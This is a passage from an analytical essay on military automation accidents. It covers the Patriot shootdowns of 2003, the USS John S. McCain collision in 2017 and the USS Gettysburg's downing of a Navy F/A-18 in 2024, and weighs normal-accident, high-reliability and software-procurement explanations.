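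Patriot units missed another chance to learn during the war. The Army information paper by Douglas reported that sites in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan had not told one another about the anomalies they were seeing. High reliability researchers would regard that as a basic failure, because an odd track that does no harm at one site may be the only warning another site gets.

The clock error at Dhahran in 1991 had also been a known weakness of the Patriot, but engineers can correct such an error with a few lines of code. The failures of 2003 were harder to fix because the crews trusted the system too much, which new code could not correct, and they had no single moment when they learned this.

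### Normal accidents or misplaced trust

The two shootdowns fit Scharre's reading of them as normal accidents in several ways. Both involved chains of small failures across different organisations, and the Patriot crews had little time to work out what was wrong.

Scharre divides control of an automated system into the ability to predict what the machine will do in its surroundings and the ability to correct it when it does something else. Both failed in the F/A-18 case. The tactical director did not predict that his order would launch a missile, and once it had, he had only the missile's flight time to realise this and abort.

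Hawley traces the shootdowns to much earlier decisions. In his view, the Army had automated functions without working out what people would still have to do, and had then taught those people to trust the automation. He told his director that he was not surprised by the shootdowns and later described them as incidents waiting to happen. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked him how crews could stay vigilant after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Laboratory research gives reason to doubt that anyone can do this reliably. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised training built on "rote drills" and wrote that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

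Yet Hawley also calls the shootdowns normal accidents in Perrow's sense, and says that operator mistakes of this kind will always be possible. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his evidence. Perrow reserved the term for interactions that nobody foresaw, whereas Hawley's team wrote that the most surprising thing about its findings was the lack of surprises. If tests had shown the misclassification, exercises had shown the IFF failures and a psychologist had warned about operators' trust in the system, then someone already knew about most of the causes.

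Judging the two shootdowns separately narrows the disagreement. The Tornado shootdown looks more like a preventable error than a normal accident. Nobody could have foreseen the exact combination of a silent power failure, missing codes and a descent at the wrong angle, but the inquiry found several weaknesses that would have endangered any friendly aircraft with a failed transponder, and the Army could have narrowed the missile criteria or taught crews about false alarms at modest cost. The F/A-18 shootdown supports Scharre better, because a new safeguard, an old setting and a false track interacted within seconds. Even there, the false track was dangerous mainly because the batteries were in a mode that Hawley had been warning about for a decade.

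Less is inevitable than either man's strongest statements suggest. Some friendly aircraft will have faulty transponders, and some computers will report missiles that are not there. Whether these errors lead to a launch depends a good deal on what crews have learned to do when the computer is wrong.

### Remedies and what the Army changed

The first response came after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. Hawley thought this took Patriot "out of the fight", because there is often no time to get approval to engage a ballistic missile. The Arms Control Association reported that crews had only about 90 seconds to detect and engage one of Iraq's short-range rockets. The restriction was a reliable way to prevent fratricide, but its effect on missile defence was never tested, because there were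 no more ballistic missiles for the Patriots to engage. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar limits were still in force.

Britain addressed the Tornado's part in the problem. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry asked for every aircraft's IFF to be checked after take-off, and for a cockpit warning that worked in all types of failure. The check after take-off would catch faults that investigators had not thought of as well as the one they had found. According to a press report reposted by the AI Incident Database, Britain was also fitting a new IFF system to all its Tornados.

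For the Patriot, Hawley's team recommended restoring effective control to the operators and developing more expert crews. One design change dealt directly with the standby trap. *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley's article in Armed Forces Journal, describes a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent before the system engages a track. Commanders can therefore take a second look, and returning a launcher to ready no longer gives the system permission to fire. The Army also tried a battalion-level coordination centre, modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, because it doubted that two people in a van could manage engagements alone. Such a centre gives a team more information and more people to monitor it, but the crew of the Vincennes had one too, so it does not guarantee that the team will put the information together.

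The training remedy was more ambitious. Hawley distinguishes expertise from ordinary training, in which soldiers learn a procedure until they can repeat it. He wanted crews to practise on hard cases, with an experienced instructor and detailed feedback, until they understood when the computer was likely to be wrong. His team demonstrated such a course with soldiers from a working Patriot unit, with good results. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

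The Army's personnel rules also moved operators on before they had the several years of full-time work that Hawley estimated they need to become merely competent. The aircraft carriers that Rochlin and colleagues studied had similar turnover, but long-serving petty officers helped to make up for it. Hawley wrote that Patriot units did not qualify as high reliability organisations in 2003 or 2017.

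Another reason equipment improved faster than training was administrative. If an Army test revealed a fault in a weapon, the programme manager had to produce a plan to correct it before release, and an independent evaluator followed its progress. If the test showed that crews could not operate the weapon properly, the evaluator could inform the training commands but could not require them to respond.

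By 2017 the Army had accepted that the computer is not always right, which Hawley considered perhaps the Army's most important change. It had also added oversight to the decision to fire. Its courses covered incidents like those of 2003 and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications, but they were not much longer than before.

Later tests are the best evidence of whether the fixes worked. In 2006 the Army tested software written to correct the faults found in Iraq, and mistaken shootdowns of simulated friendly aircraft were still, in Hawley's words, "all-too-frequent". He and his colleagues came under heavy pressure to support releasing the software on a promise of later repairs. In 2017 he reported that such incidents still occurred in tests of newer versions, especially when crews faced unscripted situations they had not practised.

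## The USS John S. McCain collision, 2017, and how military software is bought

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten of its sailors died in the collision. Although this was a navigation accident, it bears on the shootdowns because the ship's steering and throttle controls were automated, and the Navy later decided to change their design. Hawley blamed the Patriot shootdowns partly on choices that developers had made years before the war. Jeffrey Ding extends that idea into a general theory that many military accidents begin when officials and contractors specify and buy software, and he uses the McCain as one of his main cases.

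### Three minutes in the Singapore Strait

In 2016, the McCain received an Integrated Bridge and Navigation System built by Northrop Grumman. The system kept a steering wheel but replaced the throttle levers with touch screens. In a 2019 ProPublica investigation of the collision, Miller, Rose and colleagues found that the Navy wanted the system partly to save money. As few as three sailors could run a bridge that had sometimes held a dozen.

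Sailors could steer from five stations. The helm and the lee helm were next to each other on the bridge, and aft steering, at the stern, was for emergencies. One sailor at the helm usually handled both steering and speed, but in difficult waters a second sailor at the lee helm could take over the throttles. In the normal, computer-assisted mode, steering moved between stations only if sailors at both stations pressed a button. In backup manual mode, a sailor at any station could take over steering without the agreement of whoever had it. The designers allowed this so that sailors elsewhere could still steer if an attack destroyed the bridge.

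The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, ordered backup mode at about 4:36 that morning, after yet another of the system's many false alarms. About 45 minutes later he saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at once, and he told the lee helmsman to take the throttles. The times below come from Miller and colleagues and from the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the official Singaporean report.

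| Local time | What happened to the controls | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| 5:20:40 | As sailors began to move the throttles to the lee helm, the steering moved there too | The helmsman's wheel did nothing, so he reported a loss of steering |
| 5:22 | The lee helmsman slowed only the port (left) propeller | He thought he was slowing both |
| 5:23:01 | Aft steering took control with an emergency button | Someone at last had the steering |
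| Seconds later | A sailor on the bridge pressed the same kind of button, which brought control back to the helm | He thought it sent control to the stern |
| 5:23:27 | Aft steering took control again, and a sailor tested the rudder by turning it 33 degrees to port | The steering worked, but the ship was now turning faster towards the tanker |
| 5:23:58 | The tanker's bow hit the destroyer's port side | |

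The steering never failed. The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to starboard against a current, and once his wheel stopped working, nobody corrected for it and the ship began to drift left. The throttles made the turn much worse. While the helm controlled them, the two propellers were "ganged", so moving one slider on the screen also moved the other. The transfer broke that link, and someone had to restore it by ticking a box. The lee helmsman remembered doing so, but the ship's data showed the propellers still running separately. When he obeyed an order to slow down, the starboard propeller kept pushing at nearly full speed. Sanchez recalled staring at an indicator that showed the rudders at zero while his ship swung to the left.

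Nobody has established exactly how control of the steering moved between consoles. The three sailors at the consoles denied touching anything that could have transferred it, and the system's logs showed no malfunction. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought someone had probably taken control by mistake at the lee helm, according to the findings reprinted in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*.

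The tanker Alnic MC struck compartments where sailors were asleep. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S McCain Collision* reports that the impact crushed one compartment from 15 feet wide to five, and that fuel and water filled it in less than a minute. Two of the twelve sailors inside escaped. Another 48 people on the McCain were injured.

The tanker's master had assumed that a warship would be fast enough to pass ahead of him, and he reduced his engine speed only moments before the impact. To check whether this mistake was unusual, the Singaporean investigators put another mariner in a simulator. The second mariner also slowed down instead of turning, although he ordered full astern. One participant is too few to show much about how common the mistake was, and the test covered only the tanker's side of the collision.

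### Screens, training and the watch

The design contributed directly to the collision because backup mode let control of the steering move between stations without anyone's agreement, and transferring the throttles separated the controls for the two propellers. The screens showed which station had the steering, but in a small box with green text only slightly larger than ordinary print. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* quotes the NTSB's argument that mechanical throttles give an operator immediate feedback by touch. A sailor with his hands on two levers would probably have noticed that he had pulled back only one.

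Better training could still have prevented the collision. The NTSB concluded that if someone at the helm had pressed the emergency button there as soon as the wheel stopped responding, the crew would have regained steering and probably avoided the collision. But many sailors on the McCain thought this button sent control to the stern. The chief petty officer who trained them had himself received at most an hour of instruction. Some of the watch had come from the cruiser Antietam, which had different controls, and he had cleared them for duty without proper training.

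ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* found that the Navy's manual did not fully explain how to split steering and throttles between stations in backup mode, and did not mention ganging. An instructor who followed the manual closely would not have taught the two things the crew most needed to know, so it is hard to treat training as a cause separate from design.

Sanchez was responsible for the watch arrangements. For narrow waters the Navy uses a larger team with specialist helmsmen, and on the McCain this team was due at 6:00, about forty minutes after the ship entered the strait. The Diplomat (2017) reported that Sanchez had delayed it to let the crew rest, against the advice of his senior officers. He did so because the destroyer Fitzgerald had collided with a merchant ship off Japan two months earlier, killing seven sailors, and he had heard that some of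 the Fitzgerald's crew had been working 100-hour weeks. But the delay left the helm to a sailor who had steered alone only six times and had just taken over so that a colleague could eat, and the lee helmsman was still acutely fatigued.

Of the three, the watch was the easiest to fix that morning, because an experienced helmsman might not have needed to hand over the throttles in heavy traffic. The design matters more for other ships, because a single wrong press could take the steering away from the helmsman on any destroyer with the same controls.

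Official accounts attribute the collision mainly to people. Miller and colleagues report that the Navy held Sanchez, his officers and his senior sailors immediately responsible because they had trained the crew laxly and Sanchez had not added more sailors to the watch. NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The probable cause statement lists backup mode as a contributing factor but does not mention the touch screens, although the NTSB found separately that their design had made the crew's errors more likely.

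Both accounts give little attention to the captain's distrust of the system. It had issued 63 alerts in August alone, mostly about steering, and his engineers had called it "unstable". He and two other captains had agreed that its automated functions were too complex for crowded waters. He therefore chose the mode that seemed to give him more direct control, without knowing that it removed a safeguard. The Patriot crews had trusted their computer too much, but on the McCain, months of false alarms had made a steering failure seem plausible, and the officers concentrated on the rudder while the propellers turned the ship.

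The collision resembles the accidents Perrow described, because a feature meant for battle damage, a broken link between two propellers and a misunderstood button combined within minutes. But people in the Navy already knew of several weaknesses. Technicians had sometimes disabled the touch screen because accidental taps moved the rudder. In 2014 officials discovered that one component malfunctioned if it tracked more than 150 ships, and told crews to delete tracks before reaching that number. According to Miller and colleagues, the Navy's database of problems with major ship systems contained no report on the navigation system until 2018. The Navy's own investigators wrote that nobody had clearly told operators about the system's "known vulnerabilities". Sailors had coped with the faults well enough that senior officers had little reason to notice them.

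### The return to physical throttles

As its first remedy, the Navy instructed the captains of all its destroyers to assign one sailor to steer and another to control speed whenever they used the system. Sanchez had given the same order, which began the sequence that led to the collision. Splitting the work is sensible if the crew can transfer the controls correctly, but otherwise it adds a hazard. About a year later, the Navy began requiring captains to certify that their crews knew how to make the transfer.

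Naval Sea Systems Command also surveyed the fleet and found that crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. In August 2019, USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* reported that the Navy would start to reinstall physical throttles on destroyers within 18 to 24 months. Fierce Sensors' *Navy ditches modern touchscreen helm control for physical throttle in some destroyers* put the first installation earlier, in summer 2020, and named one destroyer in service and one under construction as the first to receive the throttles. Neither was the McCain, which returned to operations in June 2020.

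By December 2019 the Navy planned to fit throttles and simpler screens to new destroyers and 32 existing ones over seven years, with Northrop Grumman again doing the work. That schedule would end around the close of 2026, but the plan does not show how many ships have the new controls.

Physical throttles would deal well with the mismatched propellers, but they would not stop another station from taking the steering in backup mode. Preventing that still depends on software and training. The survey is limited evidence because it measured what sailors preferred after a fatal accident. A simulator trial that counted errors with each kind of control would have been a better test.

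### Ding's theory of how accidents begin

Much military software comes from a waterfall process. Officials write the requirements, and a contractor designs, builds, tests and delivers the system in that order. Its operators have little say until the tests near the end. In *Machine Failing*, Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that placed 70 to 90 percent of safety-related decisions in the concept stage, before testing begins.

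He describes three routes from a waterfall process to an accident.

- Poor interfaces. Designers who rarely meet operators produce controls that are hard to use under stress. Hawley told Ding about an early Patriot interface so sensitive that "an insect could land on it" and change the settings. The Army issued it anyway, because it had already paid for it.
- Undiscovered hazards. Developers do not know how crews will really use the system. Nobody expected Patriot crews to run the computer continuously for as long as they did before the Dhahran attack.
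- Known hazards that are too costly to fix. Operators find a problem in testing, but by then a correction would mean redesigning the system, so they receive a warning or a workaround. The order to delete tracks on the destroyers is a good example.

According to Ding, the process persists partly because established contractors hold large programmes based on it and could lose work to rivals if the military changed its methods.

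The three theories direct an investigator to different evidence:

| | Normal accident theory | High reliability view | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important people | The military units that run the system | The same units | Contractors and procurement officials |
| Most important decisions | Design and operation together | Training and operation after delivery | Contracts and requirements, often a decade or more earlier |
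| What sets off the accident | Parts interact in a way nobody expected | Operators fail to contain a mistake | A predictable problem that nobody has corrected |

To test the competing theories, Ding looked for evidence that only his own predicts. The clearest evidence would be a known hazard that came from the development process, did not make the system more complex, and could not have been fixed by training. He then asked whether the development process had caused the complexity or poor training that the older theories emphasize.

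The McCain collision partly fits the theory. The Navy modernised the bridge without consulting its own human-factors engineers, and replacing mechanical throttles with touch screens conflicted with the Defense Department's design standards. It asked crews what they wanted only after the collision had killed ten people. But the collision does not pass Ding's strictest test, because training sailors to use one button would probably have prevented it. His other test is easy to pass, because if a poor development process counts as the cause of both complexity and bad training, almost any accident involving software can support the theory.

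He also uses the case to argue against the high reliability view that experienced people should be free to depart from procedure. Sanchez had 19 years in the Navy, and his departure from procedure made the ship less safe. Defenders of that view could reply that he was an expert in ships but not in this system. The objection is fair, but it doesn't explain how a captain could have become an expert in the system when the manual on his bridge was three years out of date.

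### The Kabul airlift

Ding contrasts the collision with the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the United States and its allies flew out more than 120,000 people in 17 days. The US Air Force assigned arrival and departure times with a planning tool. The Air Force's own software unit, Kessel Run, had developed the tool in short cycles, with users testing each version and asking for changes. Kessel Run had replaced a programme that Lockheed Martin began in 2006 and that still involved few users a decade later.

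The tool began to fail during the evacuation because planners were entering far more flights than it was designed to handle. Within 12 hours the team had added computing power and changed the display to fit more missions. The developers tried out the changes on a separate copy while liaison officers asked the planners what they needed. Kessel Run's former head told Ding that the repair would have been impossible if users had first seen the software as a finished product.

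This is good evidence that close contact with users speeds up repairs, but weaker evidence about accidents, partly because several of the favourable judgements come from the Air Force and from people who worked at Kessel Run. The overload was itself a hazard that the iterative process had not revealed in time. Ding acknowledges that the case covers a single operation and that the possible harm was different, since a planning error might have left an aircraft without fuel support and forced it to land somewhere that refused its passengers. He also doubts that continuous releases suit nuclear command systems. A 12-hour repair would be too slow for a Patriot crew that has a minute to decide.

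### What four cases leave open

Three accidents and one success are too few to establish an accident rate for either way of buying software. If 90 percent of comparable military systems came from waterfall projects and the process made no difference to safety, there would still be a 73 percent chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) that three accidents picked at random all involved such systems. Even if none of the 2,627 Kabul flights had a serious planning error, the true error rate could be as high as about one in 880, at 95 percent confidence.

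A better study would compare accidents per year of use in similar systems built each way. The destroyers allow a rough comparison for one design, with mixed results. Ships with the new touch-screen controls sailed for years without a major accident, while the Fitzgerald, a destroyer in the same fleet that lacked them, had a fatal collision that summer. Overwork and poor training were therefore dangerous even without the touch screens.

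Earlier advice from users would not always change the design either. Jaffe asked for an altitude-trend indicator on Aegis while RCA was still developing it, and his managers refused. Ding adds in a note that the managers had some valid reasons, including crowded displays and a radar beam that could make the calculation unreliable. Jaffe complained that the Navy officers who advised RCA had not operated such systems themselves. If he was right, it matters a great deal which users the developers listen to.

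Faster updates also carry risks. Northrop Grumman kept improving the navigation system used on the McCain as it was installed on successive ships, so sailors found different controls on different destroyers, and manuals and training fell behind. More frequent releases could make these problems worse unless each one comes with new instructions and time to practise. This will matter for air defence too, since the Navy has been moving Aegis towards more continuous development.

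The Defense Department has promoted iterative methods for years, though Ding notes that it usually presents them as a way to improve efficiency, not safety. He cites an assessment by the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre, which found that the department's practice lagged well behind its statements. In a March 2025 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the department's Software Acquisition Pathway, a faster procedure with regular input from users, the preferred route for software in weapons programmes. The change meets part of Ding's demand, but it will help with problems like the McCain's only if ordinary operators, including tired and inexperienced ones, try the controls while the developers can still change them.

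## USS Gettysburg and the Navy jet it shot down, 2024

Software faults also contributed when the US Navy shot down one of its own jets over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which uses Aegis as the Vincennes did, mistook two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman for cruise missiles and fired at both. They destroyed one, but its two crew members ejected and survived. The Navy released its 152-page command investigation on 4 December 2025, with many passages blacked out. Both sides of the argument over whether such accidents are inevitable can find support in it.

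### The night of the shootdown

The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Truman's group had been in the Red Sea for about a week, and the Gettysburg had arrived on 18 December. The cruiser's crew ran air and missile defence for the group but had not helped plan the group's first strike on Yemen. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes the investigators' finding that members of the watch team did not understand the timing of the strike or the plan for the jets' return.

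The carrier launched the strike at about 5 p.m. Universal Time (8 p.m. local time). Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft automatically share positions and identities, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. Universal Time. The Houthis responded sooner than the Navy had expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the Gettysburg, told investigators that the change surprised him and that he had called his superiors to voice concern. The carrier's strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones that night, according to a US official cited in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

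As the jets came back, a new watch took over in the cruiser's combat information centre. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage because a helicopter was landing, and they restored it only shortly before the engagement. Some radio messages went unacknowledged. The crew came to believe that the carrier had already recovered all its aircraft, so when two F/A-18s appeared as "unknown", they took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

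The Gettysburg launched two SM-2 missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. The jet in front, which had been refuelling other aircraft, was about to land. In The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the jet's pilot describes watching the missile and assuming it was meant for a Houthi drone or missile until it turned towards him. He and his weapon systems officer ejected just before it hit. The crew of the jet behind saw the explosion and then another missile coming at them. They switched on the afterburners and prepared to eject, but the missile's motor burned out and it passed one or two plane lengths behind them. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

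The times given in Air Force Times put the launches at about 2:25 a.m. local time in the Red Sea, while The War Zone puts them shortly before 2 a.m. Some accounts date the shootdown to 21 December because of the gap between Zulu and local time.

At 11:25 the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly tracks where the display had earlier shown a cruise missile. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who oversaw the fighting for the admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Other calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

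Those five minutes have become the best-known detail of the incident, but most of them could not have affected either jet, because the ship fired its second missile within about a minute of the first. A quick order might have stopped the second launch, and Task & Purpose reported that investigators thought the admiral should have prevented it. Nobody on his staff had a realistic chance to save the first jet after the ship fired at it, so someone needed to correct the identification before then.

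### The faults that combined

Investigators found problems with equipment, planning and training, many of which predated that night's fighting. The table combines accounts from The War Zone, Air Force Times, The Aviationist and The Washington Times (2025).

| Condition | What it took from the crew | Who knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Intermittent IFF | Dependable replies from friendly aircraft | Several watchstanders had seen frequent faults, but the new watch did not know IFF was malfunctioning |
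| Degraded Link 16 | The jets' own reports of position and identity | People on the ship had seen it drop out repeatedly for days |
| Radar coverage reduced for the helicopter | Continuous tracking of returning jets | The crew, who had reduced it themselves |
| Radar fault on the E-2D Hawkeye, the group's airborne radar aircraft | An independent view of the same airspace | Unclear |
| Change of watch | People who remembered the evening's tracks and faults | The crew, since watches change on a schedule |
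| Seven of the previous 45 days spent with the group | Practice with the carrier's aircraft and staff | The group's commanders |

The IFF kept old replies on the screen, failed to show encrypted ones, and did not always match a reply with radar data shared by other ships. An operator who saw a correct reply one minute and nothing the next could not easily tell whether the aircraft or the equipment had changed. The Aviationist reported the IFF and radar malfunctions but wrote in the same article that no mechanical failures had contributed to the shootdown, which can be true only in a narrow sense of "mechanical".

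The group lacked joint training because the Navy cut a planned ten-day exercise for the whole group to two days when the East Coast was short of ships to refuel it. A member of the group told investigators that people had rushed through a list of tasks and never got to try another method when one did not work. Rochlin and colleagues thought long practice at sea before a deployment helped make carriers reliable, but the Gettysburg's crew did not get it.

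### The case for a system accident

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, makes the most detailed argument that the crew were caught in a wider failure. He wrote Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* months before the Navy released its findings and relied on unnamed sources, so his technical details are weaker evidence than the investigation's.

By his account, the Gettysburg had a safeguard against this mistake. Before any missile launch, the system automatically sends an encrypted IFF query to the target, and the crew cannot fire if a valid reply comes back. At least one operator had received such a reply from the jet. Then the crew reduced the radar coverage for the helicopter and lost track of the jet. When the radar found it again, an operator labelled it a "vampire", the naval term for an incoming missile.

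Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions. He reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. According to Eyer, the Navy's engineers had known of this kind of fault since 2021. A separate network that pools radar data from several ships and aircraft would have identified the jet on its own, but it was out of action. The ship's crew knew about the outage and had not reported it.

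Eyer traces much of the missing information to the program that connects the IFF equipment to the rest of Aegis. Three kinds of message were getting stuck in it: encrypted IFF replies, the aircraft's own position reports over Link 16, and reports from the electronic warfare operators. He says the Navy's engineers rushed the program into service with these faults and did not tell the crew.

If he is right, the crew had far less protection than they thought. Suppose each of the three sources fails to identify one friendly aircraft in ten. If the failures are independent, all three will miss the same aircraft only once in a thousand. But if half of each source's failures come from a single fault that blocks all three, they will all miss about one aircraft in twenty, which is fifty times as often. An operator who sees nothing from any of the three will naturally read this as three separate signs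 of an enemy, when it may be one software fault. This is the kind of hidden connection that Perrow meant by interactive complexity.

The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* adds that the Gettysburg was the first ship of its class to complete a deep modernisation, which included major upgrades to its air defences. The new equipment may therefore have had faults that the crew had not yet learned to recognise, as happened on the destroyer McCain.

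Eyer concludes that the faults combined to make the engagement "inevitable", but his own evidence contradicts this. He identifies two operators on the cruiser who had information that could have stopped the shot. He also says that a woman on the carrier broadcast over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not persistently or forcefully enough for anyone to act on it. Any of the three might have prevented the shootdown by speaking louder or repeating themselves.

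### The case for a preventable error

Investigators said the crews had failed to speak up, though they had trained and qualified to do so. They also found that the system failures had not been properly reported up the chain of command. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, investigators blamed people at several levels for missing warning signs and relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, which is a fair description of automation bias.

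The meaning of a missing IFF reply depended on what the crew believed about the system. Suppose that ten friendly aircraft approach the ship for every attacker and that attackers never send a valid reply.

| Friendly aircraft whose replies go missing | Chance that an aircraft without a reply is hostile |
|---|---|
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 25% |

These figures are invented, but they show why the change of watch was so damaging. A team that believes its IFF nearly always works can reasonably treat a silent aircraft as an attacker, but if it knows that a third of friendly replies are going missing, it should expect most silent aircraft to be friendly. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The previous watch could have corrected that belief in one sentence at handover, without new software or a change in the rules.

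Even when the crew know that IFF is unreliable, they need another way to identify the aircraft, such as calling the carrier or the pilot, and that takes time. Fortune (2024) reported that Houthi fire had sometimes left sailors only seconds to decide. Eyer says the ships were under orders that night to destroy anything they had not positively identified as friendly. The order made sense while missiles were arriving, but it required working identification equipment.

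By the test in Ding's *Machine Failing*, whether the shootdown was preventable depends on which weakness is considered. The crew knew that IFF often failed, and commanders knew that the cruiser had hardly trained with the group. Those weaknesses could have been corrected. The software behind the IFF failures is a harder case. A senior Navy officer told The War Zone that the Navy had "discovered" after the incident that other ships had the same IFF problem. If Eyer is right that engineers already knew of related faults, the Navy had the necessary knowledge, but that knowledge had not reached the ship. Hodges and his crew could have learned to distrust their IFF without knowing why it failed.

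The other ships had the same weakness, which allows a rough version of the comparison that Perrow recommends. More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting, and the Gettysburg is the only one known to have shot down a friendly jet. A fleet-wide IFF fault therefore cannot be a sufficient explanation. The Gettysburg's accident happened within its first four days in the area. If ships spent an average of 100 days there and faced the same risk each day, a single accident would happen that early only 4 percent of the time. This is modest evidence that unfamiliarity, and not just bad luck, mattered, although the group's first strike probably made that night more dangerous than most.

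The software connections resemble those in Perrow's system accidents, but the shootdown as a whole does not fit his strict definition, because people understood too many of the weaknesses in advance. The Navy could have predicted that a cruiser with unreliable IFF and little practice alongside the carrier's jets might misidentify one, even though it could not have predicted that a helicopter would land during a watch change while the Hawkeye's radar was faulty.

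### What investigators wrote about the captain

News accounts differ on how the investigators described Hodges's decision to fire. The War Zone quotes them as calling it "neither responsible nor prudent", but Task & Purpose, the Washington Examiner, Breaking Defense, The Aviationist and The Washington Times print "neither reasonable nor prudent", which is almost certainly the correct wording. The difference matters because "reasonable" judges the decision against what a competent officer would have done, while "responsible" sounds like a judgement of Hodges himself.

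Some accounts also cut the sentence short. The Washington Times ends it after saying that the decision could have been prevented, omitting "by action at multiple levels". The fuller passage in The War Zone begins with the faulty equipment and the poor proficiency of watchstanders on the ship and across the group, then adds that the captain had been able to understand and reduce both problems. A reader of the shortened version would think that investigators had blamed only the captain's judgement, when they had also criticised the conditions in which he made the decision.

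Elsewhere, investigators wrote that earlier decisions, "both in and beyond his control", had constrained Hodges, and that his team could not help him regain an accurate picture of events. They still judged the shot wrong given all the information available to him. That judgement depends on what counts as available. Somebody on the carrier knew that the jet was friendly, and by Eyer's account so did an operator a few steps from Hodges, but he could not act on what they did not convey to him. The verdict is fairer as a judgement of how he had prepared his team than of what he did in the final minute.

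### Repairs and retraining

Navy officials told The War Zone in December 2025 that the service had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting faults in Aegis. Another F/A-18 that the Truman's group lost in May was worth slightly more, $60 million according to Breaking Defense. It is therefore difficult to argue that the repairs would have been too expensive before the accident, although nobody could then have known which faults would lead to the loss of an aircraft.

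The officials admitted that the IFF problem existed "across the board", not only on cruisers. They said the Navy had worked with its contractors to find and fix it and was still correcting the remaining software faults. One of them called the contractors' speed over the previous two years very impressive. But the repairs began in earnest only after a shootdown, and the ships had meanwhile used the faulty software in combat.

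The Navy also started 15 initiatives across its combat training organisation and set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to bring lessons from accidents into training. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending it to dozens of units and commands. These measures address poor teamwork, which investigators considered as important as faulty equipment. They do less about the shortage of refuelling ships that cut the group's exercise to two days. A senior official also acknowledged that 18,000 Navy positions at sea were unfilled, which makes it harder to give crews time to train.

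In January 2025 the Navy's vice chief, Admiral Jim Kilby, promised to apply the lessons of the shootdown in real time (Breaking Defense, 2025). But according to Air Force Times, investigators found that details had reached social media because the aircrew who had been shot at were upset that nobody seemed to be acting to prevent a repeat or holding anyone accountable.

The amount spent and the number of initiatives measure the Navy's effort but don't show that crews now make fewer mistakes. An absence of further shootdowns will not show it for a long time either. By January 2025, the Navy had been fighting off Houthi attacks for about 15 months and had lost one jet to its own missiles. If one shootdown every 15 months is the true average rate, the Navy would need about 45 months of similar fighting without another before the chance of such a result without any improvement fell below 5 percent.

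Tests could give an answer much sooner. The Navy could fly its own jets back towards a cruiser during a simulated attack, disable the IFF without telling the crew, and count how often the crew identifies the jets correctly. It could repeat the test with crews who had not yet taken the new training. It could then publish the results as percentages without revealing how the equipment works. The senior official who spoke to reporters in December said he could not state "with full confidence" that the Navy had addressed everything that might happen.

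### Thirty-six years after the Vincennes

The public accounts of the 2024 shootdown show no sign of the errors made in 1988, when a climbing aircraft was reported as descending and two ships confused their track numbers. If Eyer's description is right, the Gettysburg's automatic IFF check would have prevented the shot if the jet's reply had got through. Such a check would not have protected Iran Air Flight 655, because airliners do not carry encrypted military IFF.

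On the Vincennes, Aegis had the aircraft's correct altitude and people passed on a false one. The problem on the Gettysburg was nearly the reverse, because the ship's displays showed an unknown track while people in the group knew what the aircraft was. Better displays were a sensible remedy for the first problem, but they do not show when data have failed to reach them, and a crew that has learned to rely on a clear display may be more vulnerable when information is missing from it. The Patriot crews of 2003 had already shown this.

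The failure to use a colleague's correct information did recur in 2024, when warnings from the carrier and over the voice circuits had no more effect than the doubts about the airliner had in 1988. The TADMUS research was meant to correct this failure, and by 2024 the Navy certified crews in forceful backup, but investigators still listed the lack of it as a cause.

Both captains also fired under rules that treated an aircraft as a threat until there was evidence that it wasn't. As long as the Navy keeps its ships within missile range, it will probably keep a similar rule, and the safety of friendly aircraft will depend on how well crews can identify them.

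Fogarty found no culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy after 290 people had died, whereas the 2025 investigators called a captain's decision unreasonable after an accident that killed nobody. This may be partly because Hodges had better equipment and the jets were friendly, so investigators could expect more of him than of Rogers. A navy can also admit a mistake more easily when the victims are its own aviators and the incident has not caused a dispute with another country.

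### Blame and the moral crumple zone

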